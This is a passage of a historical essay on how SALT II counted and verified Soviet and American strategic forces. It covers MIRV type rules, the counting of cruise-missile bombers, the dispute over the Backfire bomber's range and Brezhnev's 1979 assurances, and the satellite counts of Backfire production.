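Flight tests were fairly easy to observe. *SALT II: Verification* (1979), which Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman of Ohio State University wrote as testimony for a mock Senate hearing, described how radars and infrared sensors on ships near the impact area could detect a MIRV test. Radar could count the warheads directly. Analysts could also infer the number from the movements of the "bus", the part of the missile that releases each warhead on its own path after the main rocket has finished firing.

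They also roughly estimated the chance that a weapons programme could stay secret. If the United States had only an even chance of noticing each of four stages (development, testing, production and deployment), the chance of missing all four would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 percent. This calculation treats the four chances as independent, but a government that hides one stage may well be good at hiding the next. It also applies only to an entirely new weapon. Adding a warhead to a missile that has already flown with the larger number requires no new development or testing, so there is much less to notice.

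Gromyko described Soviet acceptance of the type rule as a big concession. Carter disagreed, and the Wilson Center's *Record of Conversation between Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko and President Carter* (1977), the Soviet record, has him replying that otherwise someone would have to check every missile for MIRVs. Both had a point, because the rule spared both governments an inspection system that neither was ready to accept, but it also counted any single-warhead version of a missile that had once flown with several warheads against the MIRV limit.

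At the second meeting, Carter pointed out a weakness in relying on tests. A country could test a new missile, he said, and then install MIRVs it had already proven on another one. Gromyko, who thought both sides could recognise a MIRV test, asked, "Since when was the U.S. a technically underdeveloped country?" But radar could not detect the change Carter was worried about, because it would happen after the test.

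The treaty reduced this risk by allowing each side only one new type of ICBM and by banning the deployment of any ICBM with more reentry vehicles than its type had carried in tests. A five percent test for deciding which missiles were new later caused a dispute. Even so, neither side could have seen a violation inside the other's silos. The best protection was probably military caution, because a general staff has good reason not to rely on a combination of missile and warheads that has never flown.

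### Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The type rule was difficult to apply at two missile fields in Soviet Ukraine. In October 1972 the CIA counted 120 SS-11 launchers there, which it thought might have European targets. Fred Iklé told Kissinger in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)* that the fields had 180 launchers by the autumn of 1976. All 180 were of the type that American analysts associated with the SS-19. Intelligence indicated that some held SS-19s, with six warheads each, and others held single-warhead SS-11s, but there was "no hard evidence on the mix".

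The Soviet delegation in Geneva had just told the Americans that it could count all SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 launchers toward the 1,320 limit if these two fields received special treatment. It said that more of the launchers there held single-warhead missiles than MIRVed ones, and offered to discuss this further. Iklé was pleased because the Soviet side had accepted the American position on MIRV launchers in Geneva for the first time, and the mixing of missiles now seemed confined to two places.

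An exception would have made the count more accurate, but the United States would have had to rely on a Soviet statement about the mix. American analysts would also have needed a way to detect when a crew replaced an SS-11 with an SS-19 in the same silo. Counting every silo meant that they did not need to know the mix.

In September 1977 Carter told Gromyko that the limit of 820 launchers would have to include both fields. Gromyko called the problem "artificially contrived" and said that launchers for MIRVed missiles had distinctive features that American satellites could see. He still agreed to count every launcher in both fields, but described the decision as painful.

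The American account of the facts is more convincing. Iklé was writing in secret to his own secretary of state and had no obvious reason to invent a difficulty. Gromyko did not name the features he had in mind, and his delegation would hardly have needed to ask for an exception if the silos had been visibly different.

Gromyko also made clear that Moscow was accepting the rule in light of Carter's assurance that the treaty would not limit how many Soviet heavy missiles could have MIRVs. The Americans had asked for the rule because they could not see into the silos, but the Soviet leadership accepted it as part of a trade. The final text names the two areas and includes all their ICBM launchers in the MIRV totals.

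None of these documents gives the exact number of launchers the rule over-counted, but they allow an estimate. If the Soviet statement of 1976 was true and all 180 silos held missiles, at least 91 of the missiles had single warheads. If the 120 SS-11s of 1972 were all still there, the mix was 120 SS-11s and 60 SS-19s. The CIA figure and the Soviet statement are consistent, which makes 120 the best estimate for 1976. The number could have been lower by the signing in 1979, because the Soviet Union was replacing SS-11s with SS-19s.

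An over-count of 120 would be about 15 percent of the 820-launcher limit. Only 488 of the 608 MIRV launchers the Soviet Union declared in June 1979 would then have held missiles with MIRVs. The upper limit on Soviet ICBM warheads, calculated earlier from the declared figures, would fall from 5,690 to 5,090, because 120 missiles would carry one warhead each instead of six.

The error favoured the United States, but it did the Soviet Union little harm at first because the 608 launchers it had declared were still 212 below the ceiling. The Soviet Union could also remove the error at any time by replacing 120 SS-11s at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk with SS-19s. The silos there already counted in full, so it would gain 600 warheads without adding to its treaty total.

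To prevent this from happening again, SALT II required future launchers for MIRV missiles to look different from launchers for single-warhead missiles, and it applied the same rule to submarines. The requirement did not cover construction or conversion programmes already under way when the two leaders signed the treaty.

### The count in numbers

With the treaty, the two delegations signed a table of agreed data on their forces as of 1 November 1978. The Federation of American Scientists (1979) reproduces the table, which has ten categories, each a number of launchers, bombers or air-to-surface ballistic missiles. The two governments' declarations of June 1979 used the same categories, and the treaty provided for updates at every regular session of the Standing Consultative Commission.

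The agreed table is enough to work out where each side stood under every ceiling.

| Ceiling | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400, later 2,250 | 1,054 + 656 + 574 = 2,284 | 1,398 + 950 + 156 = 2,504 |
| 1,320 | 550 + 496 + 0 = 1,046 | 576 + 128 + 0 = 704 |
| 1,200 | 550 + 496 = 1,046 | 576 + 128 = 704 |
| 820 | 550 | 576 |

The three numbers in the first row are for ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers and heavy bombers. Those in the second row are for land-based MIRV launchers, sea-based MIRV launchers and bombers with long-range cruise missiles.

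The Soviet Union was 104 launchers and bombers over the first ceiling of 2,400 and would have had to give up 254 in all to reach 2,250. The United States would have had to give up 34. Weapons in storage or mothballs also counted, so a government could make part of its cut by scrapping equipment it no longer used. Had the treaty entered into force, it would have allowed three to six months for the first reductions, depending on the weapon, and until the end of 1981 for the rest.

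The Soviet Union had more room under the MIRV ceilings and was using it. Between November 1978 and June 1979, its MIRV launchers rose from 576 to 608 on land and from 128 to 144 at sea, while its total number of launchers did not change. In its declaration for June, the United States listed one fewer heavy bomber than in November and the first three equipped for long-range cruise missiles.

The limit of 820 counted each MIRV launcher once, however many warheads its missile carried. A Minuteman III with three warheads counted the same as an SS-18 with ten. If the Soviet Union had filled its quota with 308 SS-18s and 512 SS-19s, it could have had 6,152 warheads on them. The 550 American launchers, with three warheads each, came to 1,650. The limit therefore gave designers a reason to put as many warheads as possible on each missile, unless another rule stopped them.

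### How many warheads each missile could have

SALT II limited the number of warheads on each missile, not the total across all missiles. For each existing type of ICBM, the limit was the largest number of reentry vehicles the type had released in flight tests by 1 May 1979.

Minuteman III therefore went on the list with seven, and the American promise to stay at three was in a separate common understanding.

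With seven warheads on each of 550 missiles, the United States would have had 3,850 warheads, 2,200 more than with three on each. The pledge was hard to verify. Soviet sensors could detect any new test with more than three reentry vehicles, but the missile had already flown with seven. To confirm that each missile in its silo carried only three, Soviet officials would have had to look inside. They accepted the American pledge without being able to do that.

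The limits on submarine missiles were looser. The treaty listed the most warheads each type had carried in a test, which was 14 for Poseidon and seven each for Trident C-4 and the SS-N-18. But it set the same binding limit of 14 for every submarine missile on either side, because that was the most any of them had carried in a test.

This explains why the entry for Trident lists seven reentry vehicles, although the United States had designed the missile to carry eight and intended to deploy it that way. According to an official American note in *Union of Soviet Socialist Republics-United States; Salt II Treaty and Related Documents* (1979), seven was the largest number actually released in tests up to May 1979, and the figure would have been eight if simulated releases had counted. Since the limit was 14, the United States could still deploy Trident with eight.

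In a simulated release, the bus turns towards an aim point and manoeuvres as if to release a reentry vehicle, but releases nothing. After 1 May 1979, every simulated release counted towards the missile's limit. Without this rule, a designer could have tested a missile limited to ten reentry vehicles by releasing ten and then simulating two more releases. The test would have stayed within the limit while showing that the bus could aim twelve.

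For ICBMs, SALT II restricted the number of warheads per missile both by ignoring simulated releases before May 1979 and by counting them afterwards. Ignoring the earlier ones kept them from raising the permitted number, and counting the later ones stopped either side from practising the release of more warheads than that. Each side could enforce the rule on later simulations because it could follow the movements of the other's bus in flight.

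Decoys and other devices meant to confuse missile defences did not add to the count as long as the bus released them by a different procedure from the one it used for reentry vehicles.

Tested maximums would have been a poor measure of the American force. If all 496 American MIRV launchers at sea had held Poseidon missiles, Minuteman III and Poseidon together would have had 10,794 warheads at the tested numbers. At the load the CIA assumed, three for each Minuteman III and ten for each Poseidon, they would have had 6,610. Adding up the tested numbers would therefore have overstated this part of the American force by more than 60 percent.

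### Bombers with cruise missiles

Carter and Gromyko disagreed about whether the Vladivostok ceilings covered cruise missiles. Carter had talked to Ford and Kissinger and was convinced that the Americans had discussed only ballistic missiles. Gromyko replied that the leaders had made no exception for any type of missile.

In the 1975 joint draft, the Soviet side proposed counting every air-to-surface missile, ballistic or cruise, with a range above 600 kilometres. Each bomber would have counted toward the ceiling of 2,400 as the largest number of such missiles it was equipped to carry on one mission. Under that rule, 120 bombers with 20 cruise missiles each would have used up the ceiling. The American text applied this rule only to ballistic missiles.

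SALT II followed the American text. A bomber with 20 long-range cruise missiles counted once toward the 2,250 limit and once toward the 1,320 limit, while a bomber with 20 air-to-surface ballistic missiles would have counted 20 times toward the 2,250 limit. Neither side had any such ballistic missiles, so the stricter rule did not affect either side's count at the time.

In both cases an analyst would have to identify the type of bomber and work out how many missiles it was equipped to carry, so verification does not explain the difference. The treaty required this calculation for cruise missiles too, but only to apply a separate limit on the average number per bomber.

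Carter argued for treating cruise missiles leniently because they were too slow for a first strike and easy to identify in flight. That is a reasonable ground for giving them less weight than ballistic missiles, which arrive with little warning, but it does not establish how much less. The discount also favored the United States, which had 573 heavy bombers to the Soviet Union's 156 and had already begun to equip its bombers for cruise missiles.

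SALT II limited each side to an average of 28 long-range cruise missiles per heavy bomber equipped to carry them. Each bomber counted as carrying the most that any bomber of its type was equipped to carry. The two governments also agreed not to equip any existing type to carry more than 20.

Existing bombers were therefore well below the permitted average of 28 cruise missiles each, which left room for a larger aircraft later. A fleet of 120 bombers, for example, could carry 3,360 cruise missiles. If 96 were B-52s with 20 missiles each, they would account for 1,920, leaving 60 for each of the other 24. Those 24 would have to be purpose-built bombers, because the treaty prohibited converting other aircraft, such as airliners, to carry long-range cruise missiles.

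The United States had 274 places left under the 1,320 limit in November 1978. Filling them all with B-52s carrying 20 cruise missiles each would have added 5,480 warheads, more than the adjusted upper limit of 5,090 for the entire Soviet ICBM force. The rule would have allowed this, though nothing in the records of the talks suggests that Washington planned to do it.

### Telling one aircraft from another

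SALT II also applied a type rule to aircraft. Every aircraft of a heavy bomber type counted as a heavy bomber, and if one bomber of a type was equipped for long-range cruise missiles, all bombers of that type counted as cruise-missile carriers. But air forces often use one design for several jobs, and the treaty provided a way to distinguish the different versions.

An aircraft could be excluded from the count if it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features, such as the lack of a bomb bay, that showed it could not perform the relevant mission. A new coat of paint would not qualify because it does not affect what the aircraft can do. The other side had to be able to verify the difference by national technical means, and the owner could help through cooperative measures.

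The Soviet Union used 31 of its Bison aircraft as in-flight refuelling tankers and kept others as bombers. It agreed to give the tankers functionally related observable differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force, so that American analysts could see that the tankers could not serve as heavy bombers. The declared Soviet total of 156 heavy bombers seems to exclude the tankers, since adding them gives 187, fairly close to the CIA's 1972 figure of 195, which included tankers.

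The two governments treated the Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine aircraft closely related to the Tupolev-95 heavy bomber, more leniently. They agreed that the Tupolev-142 in its current form was a different type and did not have to meet the test of observable differences. They also agreed that this decision set no precedent and that the Soviet Union could keep improving the aircraft for hunting submarines. The exemption covered only the anti-submarine configuration, so it would no longer have applied if the Soviet Union had changed the aircraft for another purpose.

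The treaty also relaxed the test for existing heavy bombers, which mattered most to the United States. The United States could distinguish B-52s with cruise missiles from those without by any externally visible difference, such as a fixed fitting on the wing, even if it was unrelated to carrying missiles.

Without this provision, the three bombers that the United States declared in June 1979 could have made every bomber of their type count toward the limit of 1,320. If all 573 American heavy bombers had counted as cruise-missile carriers, the American total would have been 1,619, or 299 over the limit. The Soviet Union had the same right for its bombers, but it had far fewer of them and none with long-range cruise missiles.

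At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, the Soviet Union had to count every silo of a type because some held MIRVed missiles, while the United States could avoid counting most of its B-52s as cruise-missile bombers by marking the ones with cruise missiles. Satellites can see a mark on an aircraft but not a missile in a closed silo, which could justify the difference. But a mark unrelated to the mission shows only which aircraft the owner says are equipped for cruise missiles, and an unmarked bomber might be able to carry them too.

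All these tests applied to aircraft types that the treaty listed as heavy bombers or that met its definition of one. The two governments left the Soviet Backfire off the list and dealt with it in separate statements at the summit.

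## The Backfire bomber, 1971–1991

The Tupolev-22M, which NATO called the Backfire, was a twin-engined Soviet bomber with wings that could swing back for high-speed flight. Its designers meant it for medium-range bombing and attacks on American aircraft carriers. An American satellite photographed the first one at a factory in Kazan in August 1969, and by 1971 American analysts were arguing about how far it could fly, according to The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy*.

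Whether the Backfire counted as a heavy bomber mattered because the Vladivostok ceiling of 2,400 covered heavy bombers but not medium ones. Even without counting Backfires, SALT II would have required the Soviet Union to give up 254 launchers and bombers. American photo-interpreters later counted 131 Backfires built by July 1979 (CIA, *Backfire Production from 1969 to Mid-1983, USSR*, 1983). If all of them had counted, the cut would have risen to 385, and the Soviet Union would have had to give up another missile launcher or bomber for every new Backfire it built.

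### "Similar or superior"

SALT II's list of existing heavy bombers did not include the Backfire. The treaty also covered future types that could carry out a heavy bomber's mission "in a manner similar or superior to that of" the listed bombers (text published by the American Presidency Project).

General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the Backfire's capabilities as "similar or superior" to those of agreed heavy bombers, in a passage quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* (1978). The comparison was reasonable for payload at least, since the Backfire could carry about as much as the Bison, which both sides accepted as a heavy bomber.

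But the treaty gave no way to decide the matter. It applied the test to bombers "in the future", and the Backfire had already been in service since 1974. It did not define a heavy bomber's mission or set a minimum range, and an agreed statement left the Standing Consultative Commission to work out the criteria later. The treaty was more exact about other weapons. It set 5,500 kilometres as the range above which a missile was an ICBM, and it defined a cruise missile's range as the farthest it could fly before its fuel ran out.

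Another part of the definition could have covered the Backfire. Any bomber type equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres counted as heavy, whatever the bomber's own range. The Heritage Foundation put the operational range of the Backfire's missiles at 150 nautical miles (about 280 kilometres), but added that their maximum range might be much longer.

### From photographs to range

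By the mid-1970s the best American satellite photographs had a resolution finer than 30 centimetres. Analysts could measure a Backfire's fuselage and check the result against a larger Tupolev-95, whose dimensions they already knew, at the same airfield. They used the outside measurements to estimate how much space inside could hold fuel, and from that the weight of fuel. They then calculated a range from the fuel weight and assumptions about the engines and how the pilot would fly.

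The last step can be written as the standard formula for a jet in steady cruise:

range = (speed × lift-to-drag ratio ÷ fuel consumption) × ln(starting weight ÷ final weight)

Fuel consumption here means the fuel burned per hour for each unit of thrust, and ln is the natural logarithm. Photographs help most in estimating the weights, much less in estimating drag, and hardly at all in estimating fuel consumption.

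Two American aircraft companies, the Royal Air Force and the US Air Force's technical analysts all produced high estimates. According to The Space Review, all four assumed that fuel filled most of the available space, that the engines performed like an improved version of a supersonic airliner's, and that the aircraft took off and cruised with the best possible aerodynamics. Their agreement was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, because an error in a shared assumption would have skewed all their estimates in the same direction.

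The CIA commissioned a new analysis, which produced a much lower estimate. The declassified papers do not show what new information the agency had. Security markings on its report suggest that it used satellite photographs and intercepted communications, and by one account it also had telemetry from test flights.

Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, objected. He argued, for example, that the redesigned production model had a larger wing and so a longer range. The CIA replied that the larger wing also had more drag, citing an unpublished NASA study. A Navy intelligence officer who reviewed the dispute in August 1976 called the evidence inconclusive and thought the results were "determined to a large extent by the assumptions with which one starts".

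Fuel capacity is the easiest assumption to check in hindsight. In the late 1970s Bill Sweetman, an aviation writer, and a colleague at the magazine *Flight International* estimated it at 50 tonnes from a grainy published photograph. They reasoned that the thin outer wings could not hold much fuel, and that tanks too far forward would unbalance the aircraft as they emptied. In 1992 Sweetman saw a fact sheet from the manufacturer that listed the capacity as 54 tonnes.

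A table from *International Defense Review*, which the Heritage Foundation reprinted, had given 68 tonnes. That is exactly a take-off weight of 130 tonnes minus 52 for the empty aircraft and 10 for weapons.

The formula gives a range about 15 percent shorter with 54 tonnes of fuel than with 68. If the weapons stay aboard for the whole flight, the final weight is 62 tonnes in both cases, while the starting weight falls from 130 tonnes to 116 and the logarithm of the ratio of starting to final weight falls from 0.740 to 0.626. An analyst who assumed 68 tonnes when the true figure was 54, and also assumed a lift-to-drag ratio 10 percent too high and engines 10 percent too economical, would overestimate the range by 43 percent. This is an illustration, since these sources do not give the Air Force's own inputs, but it shows that the Air Force's estimate need not have contained any single large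 error.

The American agencies set out their positions in a joint National Intelligence Estimate of December 1976.

| Estimate of range without refuelling | Nautical miles | Kilometres |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and State Department | 3,525–4,150 | 6,528–7,686 |
| Air Force | 5,400 | 10,001 |
| Figure known after the Cold War | 3,700 | about 6,850 |

The later figure falls inside the CIA's bracket, near the bottom. The Air Force's estimate was 46 percent above it. (The Space Review also gives 1,200 nautical miles as a CIA estimate of the Backfire's range. This conflicts with the figures of December 1976 and may be a slip for the size of the reduction, since 5,400 minus 1,200 is 4,200.)

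Each side accused the other of distorting the analysis. A press column from August 1976, preserved in CIA's *Reckless Concession* (1976), called the lower estimate "politically convenient" for an administration that wanted to make a concession. In an accompanying note, George Bush, then the CIA's director, wrote that this kind of article "makes me want to climb a wall". According to the CIA's own chronology, other agencies had known of the new analysis since April 1975, after Vladivostok but well before the leak. The more specific accusation, against the Air Force, came from an engineer at McDonnell Douglas, which had done the work for the CIA. He told Sweetman that Keegan had threatened the company's F-15 fighter contract unless its team changed the numbers, but this is a second-hand account from one person. The eventual figure is better evidence for the CIA's analysis than either story.

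### What the range would have allowed

The two sides in Washington sometimes argued about different questions. How far the Backfire could fly on its own fuel was an engineering question, but whether it could reach the United States also depended on refueling by tankers, where it took off and whether the crew had to return.

The shortest route between the two mainlands is 5,500 kilometres, or about 2,970 nautical miles. A bomber with a range of 3,700 nautical miles could fly it one way with 730 to spare, but could not return. A round trip would take at least 5,940 nautical miles, more than even the Air Force's range figure of 5,400. Bases in the Arctic or eastern Siberia would have made other routes possible.

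One-way missions were therefore important to the American case. Donald Rumsfeld, Schlesinger's successor as defence secretary, said Backfires without refuelling or Arctic bases could cover "virtually all of the United States" if they landed afterwards in third countries. Given the range now known, that was a large exaggeration. But some Backfires could have reached some American targets on one-way missions, and even the CIA credited the aircraft with "marginal" capabilities against the United States.

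Every agency agreed that in-flight refuelling would considerably extend the Backfire's range, and the aircraft had a probe for it. However, the Soviet Union had few tankers. SALT II lists 31 Bison bombers converted to tankers. The Heritage Foundation counted 45 to 50 tankers and expected a new one based on the Il-76 transport, but The Space Review found no sign that the Soviet Union was building up its tanker fleet to support the Backfire.

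The first Backfire estimates for the American delegation left out refuelling because Washington wanted to keep its own large tanker fleet out of the talks, according to *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (Croker, 1980), a case study by an Air Force colonel at a State Department seminar.

Where the Backfires were based suggested that their targets were in Europe, Asia and at sea. In July 1983 the photo-interpreters found 106 in the Soviet air force's long-range arm and 102 in the navy. Croker reports that no American agency disputed this pattern, but the agencies disagreed about what it proved. Most of those behind the 1976 estimate thought intercontinental missions unlikely. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the intelligence staffs of the Army and Air Force, among others, argued that basing showed only the aircraft's current primary missions, and that Soviet leaders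 could use it differently if they chose. Only the Air Force believed that part of the force would have missions against the continental United States.

Agreeing on the Backfire's range would not have ended the argument, because its classification depended more on the choice of threshold than on the 1,700-nautical-mile error in the Air Force's estimate. The Heritage Foundation wrote that people commonly understood a strategic bomber to be one with an unrefuelled range of about 6,000 kilometres. By that standard the Backfire was strategic on every American estimate, including the CIA's, though none of them gave it enough range for a round trip.

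Neither government was consistent about what made an aircraft strategic. Soviet officials had wanted to count American aircraft based near Soviet territory because of what they could reach, while American officials had argued that the aircraft's purpose was a reason not to count them. The two governments switched arguments over the Backfire, with American officials citing its capabilities and Soviet officials citing its purpose.

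### Offers and refusals, 1973–1978

Paul Nitze tried to have the Backfire counted as a heavy bomber in 1973, and Kissinger told the delegation to drop the subject. Immediately after Vladivostok, Kissinger told reporters that neither the Backfire nor the American FB-111, a smaller bomber, would count as heavy. Senator Henry Jackson, an influential critic of the talks, wanted about 50 Backfires counted. Kissinger then told senators the matter was still open, and the delegation received permission to raise it. Schlesinger doubted anything would come of this but told the chief negotiator to "try it anyway".

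In early 1975 the United States proposed a draft treaty that included the Backfire, and the Soviet Union proposed one that did not. The chief American negotiator, U. Alexis Johnson, thought the American position was hopeless because it would have forced the Soviet Union to scrap other weapons to make room for the bomber. That July, Brezhnev gave President Ford his personal word that the aircraft could not be used against the United States.

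Kissinger went to Moscow in January 1976 with two offers. Under the first, as Croker describes it, 120 Backfires already built would stay outside the ceiling and all later ones would count. (The satellite study found only 61 built by July 1976, though its counts before 1977 are less certain.) The Soviet side refused.

Kissinger reported the second offer to Washington in *Message From Secretary of State Kissinger to the President's Assistant*. He had proposed a separate five-year agreement in which the Soviet Union would deploy no more than 275 Backfires through 1982 and the United States no more than 25 surface ships with cruise missiles. The overall ceiling would also fall from 2,400 to 2,300 by 1980.

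He paired the two weapons partly by distance. The Soviets said the Backfire had a "maximum operational" radius of 2,200–2,400 kilometres, and the American proposal allowed ship-launched cruise missiles a range of up to 2,500 kilometres. When Kissinger asked what kind of flight the Soviet figure assumed, and how far the aircraft could go at high altitude and subsonic speed, a Soviet general repeated the numbers.

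A radius is the distance an aircraft can fly out and still return, so the Soviet claim implied a range of 4,400–4,800 kilometres, at least 30 percent below the later figure. The claim may have been correct for a low or fast flight, which uses more fuel, but without knowing the flight conditions, the American side could not compare it with any of its own estimates.

Brezhnev told Kissinger that he did not reject the ideas outright. But he and Gromyko insisted that the Backfire was not strategic, and the visit ended without agreement. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, had "guaranteed" to Kissinger that the Politburo would never count the bomber, because the Politburo had accepted it as a weapon for targets around the Soviet Union's edge.

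The limit of 275 that the Soviets refused would probably not have reduced their Backfire force. The satellite study counted 223 Backfires built by July 1982 and 253 a year later, or about 238 at the end of 1982. Soviet planners may have hoped in 1976 to build more, and they also disliked the American proposal on ships. But the numbers fit Dobrynin's explanation that the Soviets objected to any rule treating the aircraft as strategic.

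Rumsfeld and the Joint Chiefs also had doubts about the trade. Ford next suggested putting the Backfire and cruise missiles in a separate three-year package with a freeze on Backfire production. The Soviet government angrily rejected this, and Ford gave up on reaching a treaty in the election year.

The American position softened under Carter. Harold Brown, the new defence secretary, cared more about protecting American cruise missiles than about the Backfire. His officials were willing to count the bomber only if the Soviet Union did not reopen the question of American aircraft based near Soviet territory, but they thought geography obliged the Soviet Union to reopen it. After May 1977 the two sides removed the Backfire from the Geneva delegations' agenda. Brezhnev regarded American doubts as an insult to his word, so Secretary of State Cyrus Vance had to raise the issue separately with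 Dobrynin.

In September 1977 Gromyko proposed a letter of assurances about the Backfire. American officials listed twelve assurances they wanted. Vance reportedly found the list so ridiculous that he left it to a subordinate. Paul Warnke, director of the American arms control agency, had told Congress that the restrictions would keep Backfires out of the Arctic and away from tankers. In April 1978 Vance asked for a constant production rate, a ban on forward bases and limits on training. Gromyko rejected parts of the request.

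### The statement at Vienna

Vance and Dobrynin met about 25 times between January and May 1979 to settle the remaining issues. On 16 June, at the Vienna summit, Brezhnev handed Carter a written statement. It described the aircraft as a medium-range bomber and made four promises:

- The Soviet Union "does not intend to give this airplane the capability of operating at intercontinental distances".
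- It will not increase the aircraft's radius of action so as to enable it to strike American territory.
- It does not intend to give the aircraft that capability in any other way, including by refuelling in flight.
- It will not increase the production rate above "the present rate".

The promises about radius and production were firmer than the other two, which expressed only an intention. The statement did not mention Arctic bases or training.

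It also did not give the present production rate. Carter asked Brezhnev to confirm that the rate was 30 aircraft a year, and Gromyko refused to answer. The next day Carter said that he had come to Vienna believing the matter was settled and that the Soviet side was putting the summit at risk. Brezhnev then confirmed the figure aloud and, according to the account Croker quotes, added, "another Soviet concession!"

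Carter replied that the United States was entering into SALT II on the basis of these commitments and considered carrying them out "essential to the obligations assumed under the Treaty". The exchange linked the Backfire to the treaty without including the aircraft in its text. Carter also said that any significant improvement in the aircraft's range or payload would be inconsistent with the assurances. The Soviet side answered that American interpretations of its statement did not bind it, the same position it had taken on the heavy-missile statement of 1972.

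### The argument in the Senate

Senators who had trouble explaining throw-weight and reentry vehicles could explain that the treaty did not count a bomber that might reach America. Croker, who favoured ratification, concluded that the Backfire had become a symbol for the treaty's opponents, although it was far from the most important issue.

Critics objected that Brezhnev had promised not to give the Backfire an intercontinental capability that American intelligence agencies agreed it already had, at least marginally. He also promised not to extend its range by refuelling, though it already had the equipment to do so. A draft report from the Senate Armed Services Committee called this "an assurance that does not assure" and warned that the Soviet Union would have nearly 400 Backfires by the time the treaty expired. A House panel added that limits observed in peacetime would mean nothing once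 a war had begun.

The forecast of 400 was probably too high, since adding 30 a year to the 131 aircraft of July 1979 gives about 326 at the end of 1985. But the objection about wartime was sound, because a commander could send the aircraft on a one-way flight despite any promise about training or tankers.

Officials defending the settlement said this hardly mattered. Soviet missiles already covered every important American target several times over, and Brown's staff thought the Backfire could only "make the rubble bounce". They called it the world's best medium bomber or the worst heavy one. The State Department considered Brezhnev's commitments legally binding and the production limit a real concession. It also pointed out that the United States was still free to build a similar aircraft. Several senators and staff gave that last argument little weight because they did not expect the United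 States ever to want one.

The defence was stronger on military value than on law. Senators had only an English text with no Soviet signature, and Gromyko had rejected American interpretations of it. In November 1979 the Foreign Relations Committee proposed making ratification conditional on the Soviet Union explicitly agreeing that Brezhnev's statements were legally binding. The Armed Services draft opposed this condition. It argued that the Soviet promises themselves were weak and that putting them in a better legal form would mislead the public.

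The Foreign Relations Committee rejected an amendment to count each Backfire as three-quarters of a strategic weapon and each FB-111 as half of one. With 131 Backfires and about 75 FB-111s, the amendment would have added roughly 98 to the Soviet total and 38 to the American one. Fractions might have described the aircraft better than counting each as one or zero. But neither government could have determined the three-quarters figure from a photograph, and the Soviet Union had refused to count the Backfire at all.

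The settlement did nothing to protect America's allies. Croker quotes a remark from the time: "while a bad Backfire kills Americans, a good Backfire kills Europeans." A Backfire that stayed within Brezhnev's assurances could still strike Western Europe, and the limit on its radius gave the Soviet Union no reason to aim it elsewhere.

### Counting the aircraft

Four years after the 1979 Vienna summit, some American intelligence officials suspected that the Soviet Union was building more than 30 Backfires a year. To check, photo-interpreters used pictures taken between 15 June and 15 July each year, when coverage was best. They counted the aircraft at the Kazan factory, test centres, training airfields and operational bases, allowed for known losses, and compared each summer's cumulative total with the previous summer's.

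| Year to mid-July | Backfires built |
|---|---|
| 1978 | 31 |
| 1979 | 22 |
| 1980 | 30 |
| 1981 | 31 |
| 1982 | 31 |
| 1983 | 30 |

The figures for the last four years add up to 122, or 30.5 a year. The analysts were highly confident that the factory had built at least 30 each year and did not believe it had built more than 31 in any year.

Taken literally, building 31 aircraft in a year violated the limit of 30. But Brezhnev had not said when a year began, and an aircraft that left the factory a week earlier or later could count toward a different annual total. Over four years the excess was two aircraft, less than 2 percent. Senator Carl Levin had asked in advance whether a 31st or 32nd bomber would be grounds for ending the treaty, but the Vienna exchange did not settle that question.

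The table also shows that the "present rate" of 30 aircraft a year was higher than recent production. The factory had built 22 in the year before Brezhnev's statement, apparently because it was retooling for a new model, so the limit allowed production to rise by more than a third. The Armed Services draft had objected that the Soviet programme would continue much as it would have without a treaty, and the production record is consistent with that objection.

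The cap still reduced uncertainty about the future. In 1976 Team B, a panel of outside experts the Ford administration had set up to reinterpret the CIA's data, predicted 500 Backfires by 1984. The factory would have had to build more than 50 a year to reach that number. A limit of 30 a year gave American planners a maximum, and they could tell within about a year if the Soviets exceeded it. They could check by counting aircraft, without agreeing on how much fuel the bomber held or what its squadrons were for.

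The promise about radius was much harder to check. The new model had different air intakes and a different nose, and 43 had appeared by July 1983. To find out whether these changes had lengthened its range, analysts would have had to repeat the kind of calculation they had disagreed about in 1976. In 1978, Vance had been unsure whether the United States could verify a ban on improving range or payload. The promise mainly gave American officials a standard to cite if they saw something obvious, such as a large new tanker force training with Backfires.

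### The declaration of 1991

START I kept the Backfire outside the treaty too. On 31 July 1991, the day the treaty was signed in Moscow, the Soviet foreign minister supplied a written declaration whose title called the aircraft the "TU-22M Medium Bomber". The American commentary reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists describes the declaration as the result of a political compromise.

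The declaration was only politically binding. The two governments used legally binding letters for another Soviet aircraft, the Bear D, a naval version of the Tupolev-95. They excluded 37 of these from START I, with exhibitions to confirm that the aircraft had only maritime equipment and restrictions on where they could be based, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*.

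START I's definition of a heavy bomber also let the two governments agree to exempt a type that met its criteria. This explicitly allowed what they had done informally in 1979, when they left the Backfire out of the count without agreeing on how to classify it. Under a binding definition, either the Soviet Union would have had to scrap other weapons to make room for the Backfire, or the United States would have had to accept in law that an aircraft able to reach America was not strategic. A production cap and a set of assurances let Brezhnev keep calling it a medium bomber and the Joint Chiefs keep calling it a heavy one, while American analysts counted how many the factory produced.

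## Disputes over a "new type" of missile and encrypted test data, 1979–1986

The two governments never agreed on a number that would have settled how to classify the Backfire bomber, but they did write numbers into SALT II for land-based missiles. Until the treaty's expiry date at the end of 1985, each side could flight-test and deploy one new type of light ICBM, and the text used a five percent threshold to define "new".

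Washington wanted this limit to slow the competition in missile quality, which the ceilings on launchers did not restrict. The American delegation first proposed a ban on all new ICBMs, then asked for one exception so that the United States could build the MX. The Soviet delegation wanted the exception to cover only single-warhead missiles, which would have allowed a planned successor to the SS-11 and ruled out the MX. It later offered to accept a complete ban, but by then the United States no longer wanted one. The compromise let each side decide what kind of light missile its new type would be, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984). The Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986) reports that Ralph Earle, the last chief American negotiator, later called the result only "a gesture" towards the limits Washington had hoped for.

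### The five percent test

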